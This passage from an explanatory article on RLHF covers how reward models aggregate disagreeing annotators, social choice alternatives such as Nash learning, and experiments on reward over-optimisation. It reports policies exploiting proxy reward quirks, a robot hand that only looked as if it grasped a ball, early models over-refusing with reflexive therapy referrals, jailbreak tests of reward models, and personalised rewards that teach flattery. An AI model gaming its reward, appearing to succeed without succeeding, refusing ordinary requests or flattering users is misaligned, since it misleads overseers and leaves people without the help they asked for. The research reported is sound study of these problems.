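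Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantee does not hold for linear rewards, which multiply each of an answer's features, such as its length or politeness, by a weight and add up the results. The Bradley–Terry fit can then break both axioms, and so can a fit that uses any of a broad class of similar penalties.

Their proof uses two groups of annotators with nearly opposite rankings of six answers. Both groups think one answer, c′, is slightly better than another, c. But the reward has only two adjustable weights, and the weights that best predict the choices the groups disagree about put c above c′. Changing them enough to correct this would make the predictions about disputed pairs slightly worse, so the fitted reward still ranks c higher, even though both groups prefer c′.

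Ge and colleagues construct a rule for linear rewards that does satisfy both axioms. It ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes, but is limited to rankings that the reward can represent and that respect every unanimous preference. The rule requires the majority preference for every pair of answers, which developers could at best estimate. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another method, which violates the two axioms less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit on both synthetic and real preference data.

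A real reward model is a large neural network whose last step is linear, but training also changes the features that feed into that step, so the model can learn a feature that separates c′ from c, which the linear model in the proof cannot do. Experiments are needed to show how far this protects real reward models, and Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical.

### How often real preferences meet the conditions

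These proofs don't show how often real annotators disagree in the ways that cause trouble. To find out whether the Borda and Condorcet winners differ, researchers would need many people to compare the same three or more answers in every pairing. RLHF datasets rarely contain such comparisons. InstructGPT's rankings cover every pairing, but each ranking usually came from one person, so there is no majority to compare with the score. Many other datasets have just two answers per prompt. A reward model then has to score an answer by its resemblance to answers to other prompts, which is far from the ideal fit assumed in the theorems.

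The evidence that hidden context affects real reward models is better. Half of Anthropic's comparisons came from annotators judging helpfulness and half from annotators judging harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both is not given the standard used for each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 4 percent of the prompts, and one trained only on helpfulness did so for 52 percent. The model trained on both did so for 25 percent, reflecting a compromise between the two standards that neither group of annotators had been asked for.

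### What comparisons cannot reveal

More labels would show more precisely how people divide on each pair, but they might not show why. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider data in which each annotator is anonymous and must pick one of two answers. Suppose 60 percent of the labels favour the gentle answer. As with the vote on the goldfish poems, very different populations could have produced them:

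- Sixty people in 100 always prefer the gentle answer and 40 always prefer the blunt one.
- Everyone wavers, and picks the gentle answer six times out of ten.
- Twenty people firmly prefer the gentle answer, and 80 have no preference and pick at random.

In the last population, nobody prefers the blunt answer. A developer would want to respond differently to each population. They might give divided users the kind of answer each prefers, but they would want to average out random wavering. If most people have no preference, the developer might do better to ask a different question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test based on these labels can reliably tell such populations apart, however many labels there are.

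Asking the same people again separates lasting disagreement from wavering:

D(two people) − D(one person twice) = τ/2

D is how often two labels differ, and τ measures lasting disagreement between people. With a 60–40 split, two randomly chosen people differ 48 percent of the time. If everyone has a fixed preference, nobody changes their answer when asked again, so the gap between how often two people differ and how often one person's two answers differ is 48 points. If everyone wavers in the same way, one person's two answers also differ 48 percent of the time, and the gap is zero. In the third population, the gap is 8 points. It would also be 8 points if nobody were indifferent, but half the people picked the gentle answer eight times out of ten and the other half picked it four times out of ten. To tell these two cases apart, developers also need to let annotators say they have no preference.

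Developers could collect both kinds of data for a small sample of comparisons. The formula assumes that only a person's lasting preference links their first and second answers. But someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make wavering look like firm disagreement.

Learning what the different groups want is even harder. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one comparison per person is not enough, even with infinitely many people. Suppose half the annotators like longer answers and the other half like shorter ones equally strongly. Every pair then splits 50–50, whether the two groups care a great deal about length or hardly at all.

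Offering three answers at once can solve this problem. If both groups care strongly about length, most people will pick the longest or the shortest answer. For example, if each step in length adds 2 points to an answer's score for one group and subtracts 2 for the other, only about 12 percent of people pick the middle answer. If nobody cares about length, each answer gets a third of the picks. The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from economics, requires linear rewards, answers that vary enough in every relevant feature, and no connection between people's preferences and the answers they see.

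Chidambaram and colleagues simulated annotators of three personality types, two of which had exactly opposite preferences. They trained a set of models to serve the different types without using each annotator's type in training. When annotators chose between two answers, the best models for the two opposite types predicted their preferences 51.5 and 55 percent of the time. When annotators chose among three, both figures rose to 58.4 percent. Models trained with the types known reached 76 and 77 percent, so three-way choices closed only part of the gap. Another solution is to collect many varied comparisons from each person, but the number needed grows with the number of weights in the reward model, which makes this impractical for a large model.

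Even if developers know exactly what each person would choose in every situation, what the person wants remains ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function could have produced that behaviour, given some planner.

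An annotator who always picks gentle answers may want gentle answers and choose well. Someone who wants blunt answers but always picks the opposite of what they want would make the same choices, and so would someone who wants nothing and picks gentle answers by reflex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the last two, even though they sound silly. Reversing both what the annotator wants and how they act on it gives an explanation about as simple as the original, and the reflex explanation is simpler than any realistic account of human biases. This part of their argument is less formal than the first, because how simple an explanation is depends on the language used to describe it.

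They conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour requires assumptions about how people make mistakes, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them. The Bradley–Terry model makes one such assumption, that people pick the answer they prefer more often than not. Few people would dispute this as a general rule, and it excludes an annotator who always picks the answer they like less.

It does not help with errors that many people make in the same direction, such as mistaking length for quality. To find these, developers would need other evidence, such as whether annotators still choose the longer answer after checking its claims. They would also have to decide that the checked judgment is the one that counts.

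## Proposals to replace the single score with another goal

No set of scores can represent preferences that form a cycle, and comparisons don't show how much people care. Researchers have therefore proposed several other training goals, which lead to different chatbots even when developers know everyone's preferences exactly.

Suppose a user has seen her best friend's husband kissing another woman and asks a chatbot what to do. Answer A tells her to speak to her friend, answer B to give the husband a week to confess, and answer C to stay out of it. Forty percent of annotators rank the answers A, B, C; 35 percent rank them B, C, A; and 25 percent rank them C, A, B.

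The majority preferences form a cycle, with 65 percent preferring A to B, 75 percent preferring B to C, and 60 percent preferring C to A. On average, B wins 55 percent of its comparisons, A wins 52.5 percent and C wins 42.5 percent, so a Bradley–Terry fit scores B highest. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives B. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, the best policy gives B 65 percent of the time, A 33 percent and C 2 percent.

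### A policy that no rival beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It reads two answers together and estimates how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. They then look for this policy:

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers an answer written by π to one written by a rival policy π′. The minimum over π′ gives π's win rate against its toughest rival, and the maximum over π selects the policy for which that win rate is highest. Any policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50 percent. A theorem von Neumann proved in 1928 implies that there is always a policy that guarantees 50 percent. When both sides use such a policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better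 by switching.

In a cycle of three answers, the Nash policy gives each one in proportion to the majority's margin between the other two. The margin is 50 points between B and C, 20 between C and A, and 30 between A and B, so the policy gives A 50 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 30 percent. Against a rival that always gives A, it wins 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 35 + 0.3 × 60 = 50 percent of comparisons, and the same holds for a rival that always gives B or C. Users see B least, although standard RLHF ranks it highest. B's high average came from its big win over C, but it loses badly to A.

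The goal assumes much less about people than the Bradley–Terry model does. It needs a preference probability for each pair of answers, but those probabilities don't have to fit a ranking. Given enough data, they also don't depend on how often each answer appears in it. In the earlier cancer example, adding the bare survival figure moved the top score from the gentle answer to the blunt one. The Nash policy gives the gentle answer either way, because a majority prefers it to each alternative.

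To train toward this goal, Munos and colleagues have the current policy and an opponent each write an answer, and the policy's reward is the preference model's probability that its answer is preferred. Their opponent is a blend of the current policy and the policy before training. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a setting that ranges from pure self-play, where the policy is its own opponent, to a fixed opponent.

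In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use self-play. The policy produces several answers, a preference model compares every pair, and each answer's reward is the share of the others it beats. The reward is again an average share of wins, but the answers being compared now change as the policy learns. If the policy gives B almost every time, A wins 65 percent of its comparisons, and training shifts the policy toward A. Once A is common, C starts to win, and once C is common, B does. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies during training approaches a Nash policy.

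They tested self-play on simulated robots, with programs supplying the preferences. When a single reward explained all the preferences, self-play needed less data than methods with a reward model. When the preferences came from groups whose combined preferences formed a cycle, self-play found the right mixture of behaviours, while the reward-model method always settled on one. Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large language model as the judge. Neither test shows whether people who disagree with each other would be happier with the result.

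Voting theorists knew this goal as a maximal lottery, a rule that Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that Nash learning approximates it. A maximal lottery picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and near-copies of an answer do not distort the result. If two populations would each choose the same lottery, so would the two combined, which helps developers merge datasets. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained models on cyclic preferences over three colours. The model trained with their method named each colour about a third of the time, while the one trained with standard RLHF settled on a single colour.

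A preference model has more to learn than a reward model. For 100 answers, a reward model needs 99 score differences, but a preference model needs 4,950 probabilities. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that preference datasets are often small and cover only some of the possible pairs of answers, so a preference model may be badly wrong about the rest. Munos and colleagues treat a probability of 65 percent as the share of people who prefer A to B. Formenti and colleagues argue that it should be one decision-maker's confidence in preferring A, in which case the game between policies no longer represents a vote.

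*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) presents a training algorithm that is simpler than standard ones and matched or beat them on language and image tasks. Developers can extend it to handle cyclic preferences.

### Whether anyone wants a random answer

The annotators in the example compared finished answers, and none of them asked for answers to be chosen by lottery. The training objective rests on the assumption that a policy that wins more of these comparisons is better. Under a lottery, the user's advice would depend on chance, and she might get the opposite advice if she asked again.

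The lottery also does poorly on a simple count of how many people get what they want. If users have the same preferences as the annotators, always giving B gives 35 percent of them their first choice and 25 percent their last. The Nash policy gives 34.5 percent their first choice and 34.5 percent their last.

Swamy and colleagues argue that randomising never leaves a large part of the population consistently unhappy. This is a reasonable defence when people use a chatbot many times and little depends on each answer, as with poems. Randomising also avoids an arbitrary choice. In a perfectly balanced cycle all three answers deserve the same score, but small errors in training will put one ahead, and standard RLHF may then give that answer to everyone.

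But this defence holds only when preferences form a cycle. If 51 percent of people prefer one of two answers, the Nash policy without a KL penalty always gives that answer, and the other 49 percent always get the one they like less. It would likewise always write the goldfish couplets, which 70 of 100 readers preferred. Even if people split exactly 50–50, a policy that always gives the same answer is still a Nash policy, because every policy wins half the time.

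Munos and colleagues argue that the goal of Nash learning is "more aligned with the diversity of human preferences". In their example, the combined preferences of three types of people form a cycle. When one type's share of the population passes a third, standard RLHF switches from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the Nash policy changes the proportions of its answers only slightly. But when there are only two possible answers, the Nash policy switches just as abruptly at 50 percent. Nash learning doesn't protect minorities because it is a form of majority rule, though one that also works when majority preferences form a cycle.

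### How far each method can fall below the best average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether these methods at least leave people well satisfied on average. They suppose that each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer, and define a measure called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit under the trained policy

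"Achievable" means within the same KL limit. A distortion of 1 means training lost nothing, and a distortion of 2 means users get half what they could have had. Gölz and colleagues look for the worst case over all possible populations, assuming unlimited comparisons.

They assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model and picks answer x over answer y with probability σ(k·(u(x) − u(y))), where u is that user's benefit. The number k sets how reliably people pick what benefits them more. The main result uses this quantity:

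D(k) = (k/2)·(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

Nash learning has a distortion of at most D(k). No method can guarantee a lower distortion when there are many possible answers and each user supplies only one comparison. Standard RLHF without a KL limit is guaranteed a distortion of at most D(k)².

| k | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning, at most | RLHF without a KL limit, at most |
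|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss occurs because σ is curved, so people's choices change less than proportionally as the difference in benefit grows. Comparisons therefore exaggerate minor preferences relative to major ones, and D(k) is the largest possible exaggeration.

For k = 5, a simple population reaches the bound. About 2.5 percent of users gain 1 from a special answer and nothing from any other. The rest gain 0.01 from every answer except the special one. Every pair of answers then splits 50–50, so one cannot tell from single comparisons which answer is special. Yet its average benefit is 0.025, against less than 0.01 for the others, a ratio of 2.53 that matches the formula. The Pell Grant example had the same structure, with a few people needing information that most found a slight nuisance.

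With a KL limit, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with k. Gölz and colleagues' construction can be checked with k = 10 and three answers, P, Q and R. Nearly all users gain 1 from R, 0.1 from P and nothing from Q, but one user in 5,000 gains 1 from Q and nothing from the others. R usually beats both P and Q. But Q beats R slightly more often than P does (about 2.5 times in 10,000, against 2.2), because the rare users who want Q almost always pick it. If R appears in the comparisons at least 21,000 times as often as P or Q, comparisons with R determine the scores, and Q scores higher than P. If the reference policy also almost never writes R, the KL limit keeps R rare in the trained policy, which then writes Q rather than P. On average, users get about one five-hundredth of the benefit they would have got from P.

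The bound is correct, but this population is very unusual. Developers usually collect comparisons between answers that the model writes, so an answer the model almost never gives would rarely dominate the data. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy. They also point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between chatbots, uses the same Bradley–Terry fit, so its top chatbot need not be the most useful on average.

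The Nash policy has a better worst-case guarantee, but it can produce a lower average benefit. If people in the three-group example gain 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and nothing from their last, the average benefit is 0.50 under the Nash policy and 0.55 from always giving B.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that standard reward models follow the Borda count, proposed *distributional preference learning* as a remedy. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range can indicate that people disagree. Developers can then train on a low percentile of the range rather than its average, which steers the policy away from answers that some people strongly dislike.

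The result depends on which percentile the developer chooses. In the three-group example, at least 25 percent of people rank each answer last, so a developer who compares the answers at the 10th percentile sees no difference. At the 30th percentile, B does best because the fewest people rank it last.

According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), distributional preference learning mainly detects hidden context and does not produce policies suited to new users. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) objects that such methods fix the shape of the distribution in advance. A bell curve, for example, has only one peak, so if half of the annotators love an answer and half hate it, the fitted curve will show most of them as lukewarm.

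Another goal is for the policy's answers to match people's choices in proportion. If 40 percent of people favour A, the policy gives A 40 percent of the time. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) trains models to answer survey questions in this way. When the possible replies have no natural order, the reward for giving reply k is, in essence:

R(k) = p(k) − f(k)

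Here p(k) is the share of people who gave reply k, and f(k) is the share of the model's answers that are k. If the model gives A 60 percent of the time when 40 percent of people chose it, each further A earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Once the proportions match, every reward is zero. The method compares these proportions separately for each demographic group, because pooling everyone hides differences between groups. The groups can overlap, because dividing people by narrow combinations of traits would leave too few in each group to measure.

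Matching the distribution of human preferences is clearly the right goal for simulating a survey. A chatbot that gives advice has a different purpose, and matching can make it less truthful. If 20 percent of people believe a false claim about a medicine, the matching policy repeats the claim in a fifth of its answers on the subject. Matching also doesn't account for who is asking. If 40 percent of users want answer A, the policy gives A to 40 percent of users, but most of the users who get it are not the ones who want it.

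Some training data contains several people's replies to the same request, but developers often waste this information. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) call the usual practice of fine-tuning on one response per prompt a "mode lottery", because it emphasises whichever valid kind of answer happened to be in the data. They study training on several responses per prompt instead.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested a similar idea in reinforcement learning. On Reddit, a request for films similar to *Arrival* may get replies from several people who each name different titles. In the paper's main dataset, a request has 5.3 such replies on average, and 88 percent of the titles were each named by only one person. The leading earlier method has a model write eight lists of recommendations, then rewards the titles that match one person's reply. A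 good list can score badly because that person happened to name other titles. The choice of person explained 85 percent of the variance in the training signal.

Li and colleagues instead reward a title if anyone named it:

R(title) = min(number of people who named it, 1)

The new method also gives every request equal weight, where the earlier method gave more weight to requests with more replies. Across seven models and three datasets, the new method reached the earlier method's 2,000-step accuracy in 25 to 53 percent of the steps. On a set of commonsense questions that about 100 people had each answered, it found 3.67 percentage points more of people's answers after 250 steps, although the earlier method caught up with longer training. The gain is mostly in speed, since the two methods usually end up at about the same accuracy. That accuracy is measured by counting matches with the same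 kind of replies that the reward uses. As a separate check, two language models that never saw the replies compared lists written by a 9-billion-parameter model, and chose the new method's lists 56 and 58 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues conclude that when several human answers are valid, training should "reward them jointly". This works well for a list, which has room for many people's suggestions, but gives little guidance when the chatbot has to choose one answer. In the three-group example, every answer is somebody's favourite, so all three earn 1 and the reward doesn't help the chatbot choose between them. It also counts a title that one person named as much as a title that everyone named. Li and colleagues tried rewarding each title by the share of people who named it, which does distinguish the two, and this worked about as well in the smallest model. Their experiment therefore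 supports using all the replies but doesn't settle how much each person's reply should count.

### Serving the worst-off group or each user separately

Gölz and colleagues cite an argument by Chakraborty and others (2024) that standard RLHF may follow the majority and ignore a minority. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and others proposed, tries to make the least satisfied group as well off as possible:

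max_π min_g E[r_g(x, y)]

Here r_g is the reward model for group g, and a KL penalty applies as usual. The goal assumes that developers can identify the groups and compare their satisfaction. In the three-group example, suppose each group gets 2 points for its first choice, 1 for its second and 0 for its third. The best policy gives each answer a third of the time. It would do the same even if the groups made up 98, 1 and 1 percent of the population.

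Developers cannot tell from the comparisons which group is worst off, because adding a constant to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices. If the group that ranks the answers B, C, A has 5 points added to all its scores, it can no longer be the worst off. The best policy then gives A two thirds of the time and C one third, and never gives B, that group's favourite. Developers therefore have to choose a common zero point and unit. They could, for example, measure each group's improvement over the reference policy, but choosing that measure is also a judgment about fairness.

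*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses a related method for goals such as the quality and faithfulness of a summary. During training, an adversary repeatedly picks whichever weighting of the goals the policy currently does worst on. The method adds little when the goals barely conflict. With one pair of reward models, the trained policy wrote nearly identical summaries whatever the weighting, and even policies trained separately for each weighting differed only slightly.

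A developer can also favour some people when deciding whose opinions to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) divides a limited budget for human feedback among types of user according to stated priorities, so at least that decision is visible.

If users want different things, the obvious alternative is to give each what they want:

max_π E[r_u(x, y)]

Here r_u is the reward for user u, and the policy can adapt y to the user. In the three-group example, this would give everyone their first choice. Some methods learn a profile from a few of a user's comparisons, and others ask the user questions chosen to be informative. All of them assume that a user's preferences are stable enough to learn, although people in the earlier test repeated only 68 percent of their choices after three days.

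Personalised models also tend to work worst for people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from them. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models that predict individual annotators' judgments did better on annotators who agreed more with others. Having more labels from an annotator did not significantly improve the predictions. The study is correlational, but it suggests that these models still rely heavily on what most people think.

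A user's own preferences can be a bad guide too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that people in Chatbot Arena votes and Anthropic's early data often preferred answers that validated what they had said, while people in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, often preferred less validating answers. So human feedback does not always teach a model to flatter, but a personalised reward could teach it to flatter the users who like it. If the woman in the example wants to hear that she should stay out of it, a chatbot that has learned this about her will tell her so.

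### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and others argued in 2024 that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions, to handle disagreement between annotators. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* cites their work in arguing that the axioms a reward model satisfies should be central to alignment. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' two-step version of the idea, developers first choose a rule f that turns people's preferences into a policy, then train the model to come as close as possible to f(preferences).

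Developers would have to say in advance which properties they want, such as respecting majorities or ignoring near-copies. No rule has all the desirable properties, but people could argue about the choice, whereas few developers chose the Borda count on purpose. Choosing the rule openly is especially important if annotators have the authority to decide, as in Coyne's third model. Developers would still have to determine who should vote and which questions should go to a vote.

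Sorensen and others (2024) distinguished three ways for a model to be pluralistic, or make room for different views. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents a range of reasonable positions in one answer. A *steerable* model can adopt a particular perspective when asked. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

Overton pluralism would work well for the woman in the example. One answer could give the reasons for telling her friend, for giving the husband a chance to confess and for saying nothing, and let her decide. Nobody in the three groups compared such an answer with A, B or C, so we can't tell from the data how many would prefer it. Overton pluralism would suit other requests badly. For example, someone who asks for a short poem about a goldfish probably doesn't want several different ones.

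Someone also has to decide which views to include. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the range as the views society considers acceptable at a given time, which makes the model's fairness depend on current opinion. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that human evaluators may disagree about which views are reasonable. If a single language model judges this for everyone, the evaluation again hides the disagreement. Covering more views may also lower an answer's average appeal, a trade-off that *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment* (2025) treats as a central difficulty.

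The goals with a definite solution in the three-group example produce these results, if users have the same preferences as annotators and there is no KL penalty:

| Goal | A | B | C | Users who get their first choice | Users who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward score | 0% | 100% | 0% | 35% | 25% |
| No rival wins more than half the time | 50% | 20% | 30% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
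| Match the shares of first choices | 40% | 35% | 25% | 34.5% | 32.8% |
| Make the worst-off group as satisfied as possible | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Give each user their favourite | 40% | 35% | 25% | 100% | 0% |

Matching gives each answer as often as personalisation does, but personalisation satisfies nearly three times as many people because it gives each user the answer that suits them.

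All five rows use the same rankings, so collecting more comparisons or modeling them more accurately would not show which row to aim for. Before training, someone has to decide whether to count individual votes, groups of people or only the person asking, and whether a strong preference counts for more than a weak one. They also have to decide whether to consider anyone else, such as the friend and her husband, who have more at stake in the answer than any annotator. None of these goals includes their interests unless the developers choose to add them.

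## Experiments on optimising against an imperfect reward model

Whichever goal developers choose, RLHF trains the policy to score well on a model of people's judgments, and that model is wrong about some answers. Researchers call a policy over-optimised when its reward score keeps rising after its answers have stopped improving or started getting worse.

Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020 with real annotators. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, letting some move much further from the starting model than others, and asked people to judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people's ratings fell while the reward model predicted more gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human ratings.

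### How much optimisation helps before it harms

Tracing such a curve precisely takes a great many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one with the higher gold reward. They then trained much smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and tracked the gold reward of the policy's answers during optimisation.

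They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy as it is, has it write n answers to a prompt, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used d = √KL. For best-of-n sampling, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9 and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10. These formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

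Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

Both a and b are fitted to the data, and b determines how soon the harm sets in. With best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Once the gain drops below zero, the answers are worse than the untrained policy's, though the proxy score is still climbing. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

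Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. Selecting answers with higher proxy scores then raises the gold reward by half a point, on average, for each extra point of proxy score, so the gold reward never falls. For answers to get worse, the proxy's errors must be biased in a particular direction as answers become more unusual. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length even when extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind cause most of the decline.

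Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked higher. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even the larger proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy started from better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty was no better than stopping early. Policies at the same distance from the initial policy had about the same gold reward whether or not training had used a penalty. They warn that this result may depend on other training settings. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, says instead that a larger penalty reduces the harm at a given distance.

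More elaborate protection can also make results worse. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a method that optimises the policy for the worst plausible error in the reward model. That method's gold reward peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their own method, which is less pessimistic because it compares each policy with the best one available under the same error, reached 1.43.

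All these gold-reward experiments leave out human inconsistency. The stand-in judge always gives the same answer the same score, and no second judge disagrees with it. The experiments therefore measure only the harm from imperfectly copying one consistent judge. Gao and colleagues also note that real labels may not match what people want. For example, a simulated robot hand that Christiano and colleagues trained with human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so.

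Bai and colleagues split Anthropic's human preference comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one of these models and scored its answers with the other. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the score used for training rose above the other, which suggests that the policy was exploiting quirks of one half of the data. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. But the test can't detect a fault that both halves share. If crowdworkers generally overrated long answers, both reward models would learn to do the same, and their scores would still agree.

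The team also had crowdworkers compare versions of the policy from different points in training. The later versions were clearly better, but by less than the reward model predicted. Bai and colleagues attribute this gap to a shortage of data about very good answers, so they collected new comparisons from their latest policies about once a week. In a controlled test, they trained two policies using about 44,000 comparisons each. The first set came only from early models, while two thirds of the second came from improved models. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the second set.

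New comparisons also become harder to learn from as the policy improves. The final reward model correctly predicted 74 percent of people's choices between early models' answers, but only 67 percent between the newest policies' answers. People are least likely to repeat their choices when two answers are similar in quality, so human inconsistency probably matters more late in training than early on.

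Early policies went too far, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This was partly because of how Anthropic had collected data on harmful behaviour. It had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. A flat refusal scored very well and was easy to learn, so the policies overused it.

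Newer models show a similar gap between proxy and gold rewards, but the gold reward falls less. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against proxies that were about 80 percent accurate, and used the average score of two larger reward models as the gold reward. By the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the rise in proxy score had no matching rise in gold reward. This share depends heavily on when training stops. In one run it was 7 percent after 50 steps and 39 percent after 600. The gold reward levelled off and ended at most a tenth of a standard deviation below its peak, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

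Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much further a policy can safely go with more data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and they trained proxies on anywhere from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly like this:

gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL allowed. The peak gold reward grew very slowly with more data, as expected from the formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40 percent. The formula also suggests that K should grow in step with ln M, so a tenfold increase in data justifies about 2.3 more units of KL.

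In some runs, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random using Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed about a third of them, and the gain still grew in much the same way. This experiment comes closer than the other stand-in experiments to including inconsistent annotators, and its result is fairly reassuring about annotators who waver. But the random labels come from a single judge's scores, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people want different things. It also used best-of-n sampling and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, without training a policy.

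Methods without a separate reward model can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure and found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

A reward model can pass an accuracy test and still misdirect training, because the test contains few of the answers that training will make common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The reward is 0.6 times an answer's chance of being acceptable plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, such as an authoritative tone.

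| Answer | How often the policy gives it | Chance it is acceptable | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Y | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Z | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, this reward looks excellent. If the policy writes two different answers, they are nearly always X and Y, and the reward puts those in the right order. Its accuracy on such pairs is 92 percent. But Z, the worst answer, has the highest reward. The formula for the ideal policy shows what happens as developers lower β, the weight of the KL penalty:

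| β | Average reward | Share of Z | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.552 | 2% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 4% | 82% |
| 0.03 | 0.620 | 7% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 23% | 78% |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 69% | 55% |
| 0.002 | 0.640 | 99.9% | 40% |

The reward rises throughout, while acceptability rises and then falls, as the gold reward did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At first, training mostly replaces Y with X, which is a real improvement. Once Y is almost gone, the only way to gain more reward is to replace X with Z.

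*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing proxy reward models that misjudge different answers. When a proxy misjudges the best answers, the policy's win rate can look acceptable after light optimisation and then collapse as optimisation continues. An accuracy score gives these mistakes no more weight than any others.

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, use the term "objective mismatch" for the general problem that better predictions of people's choices, higher reward scores and more satisfied users need not go together. They argue mainly from earlier work on reinforcement learning, where a more accurate model of an agent's environment does not always help the agent act better. Others have since tested the idea on language models.

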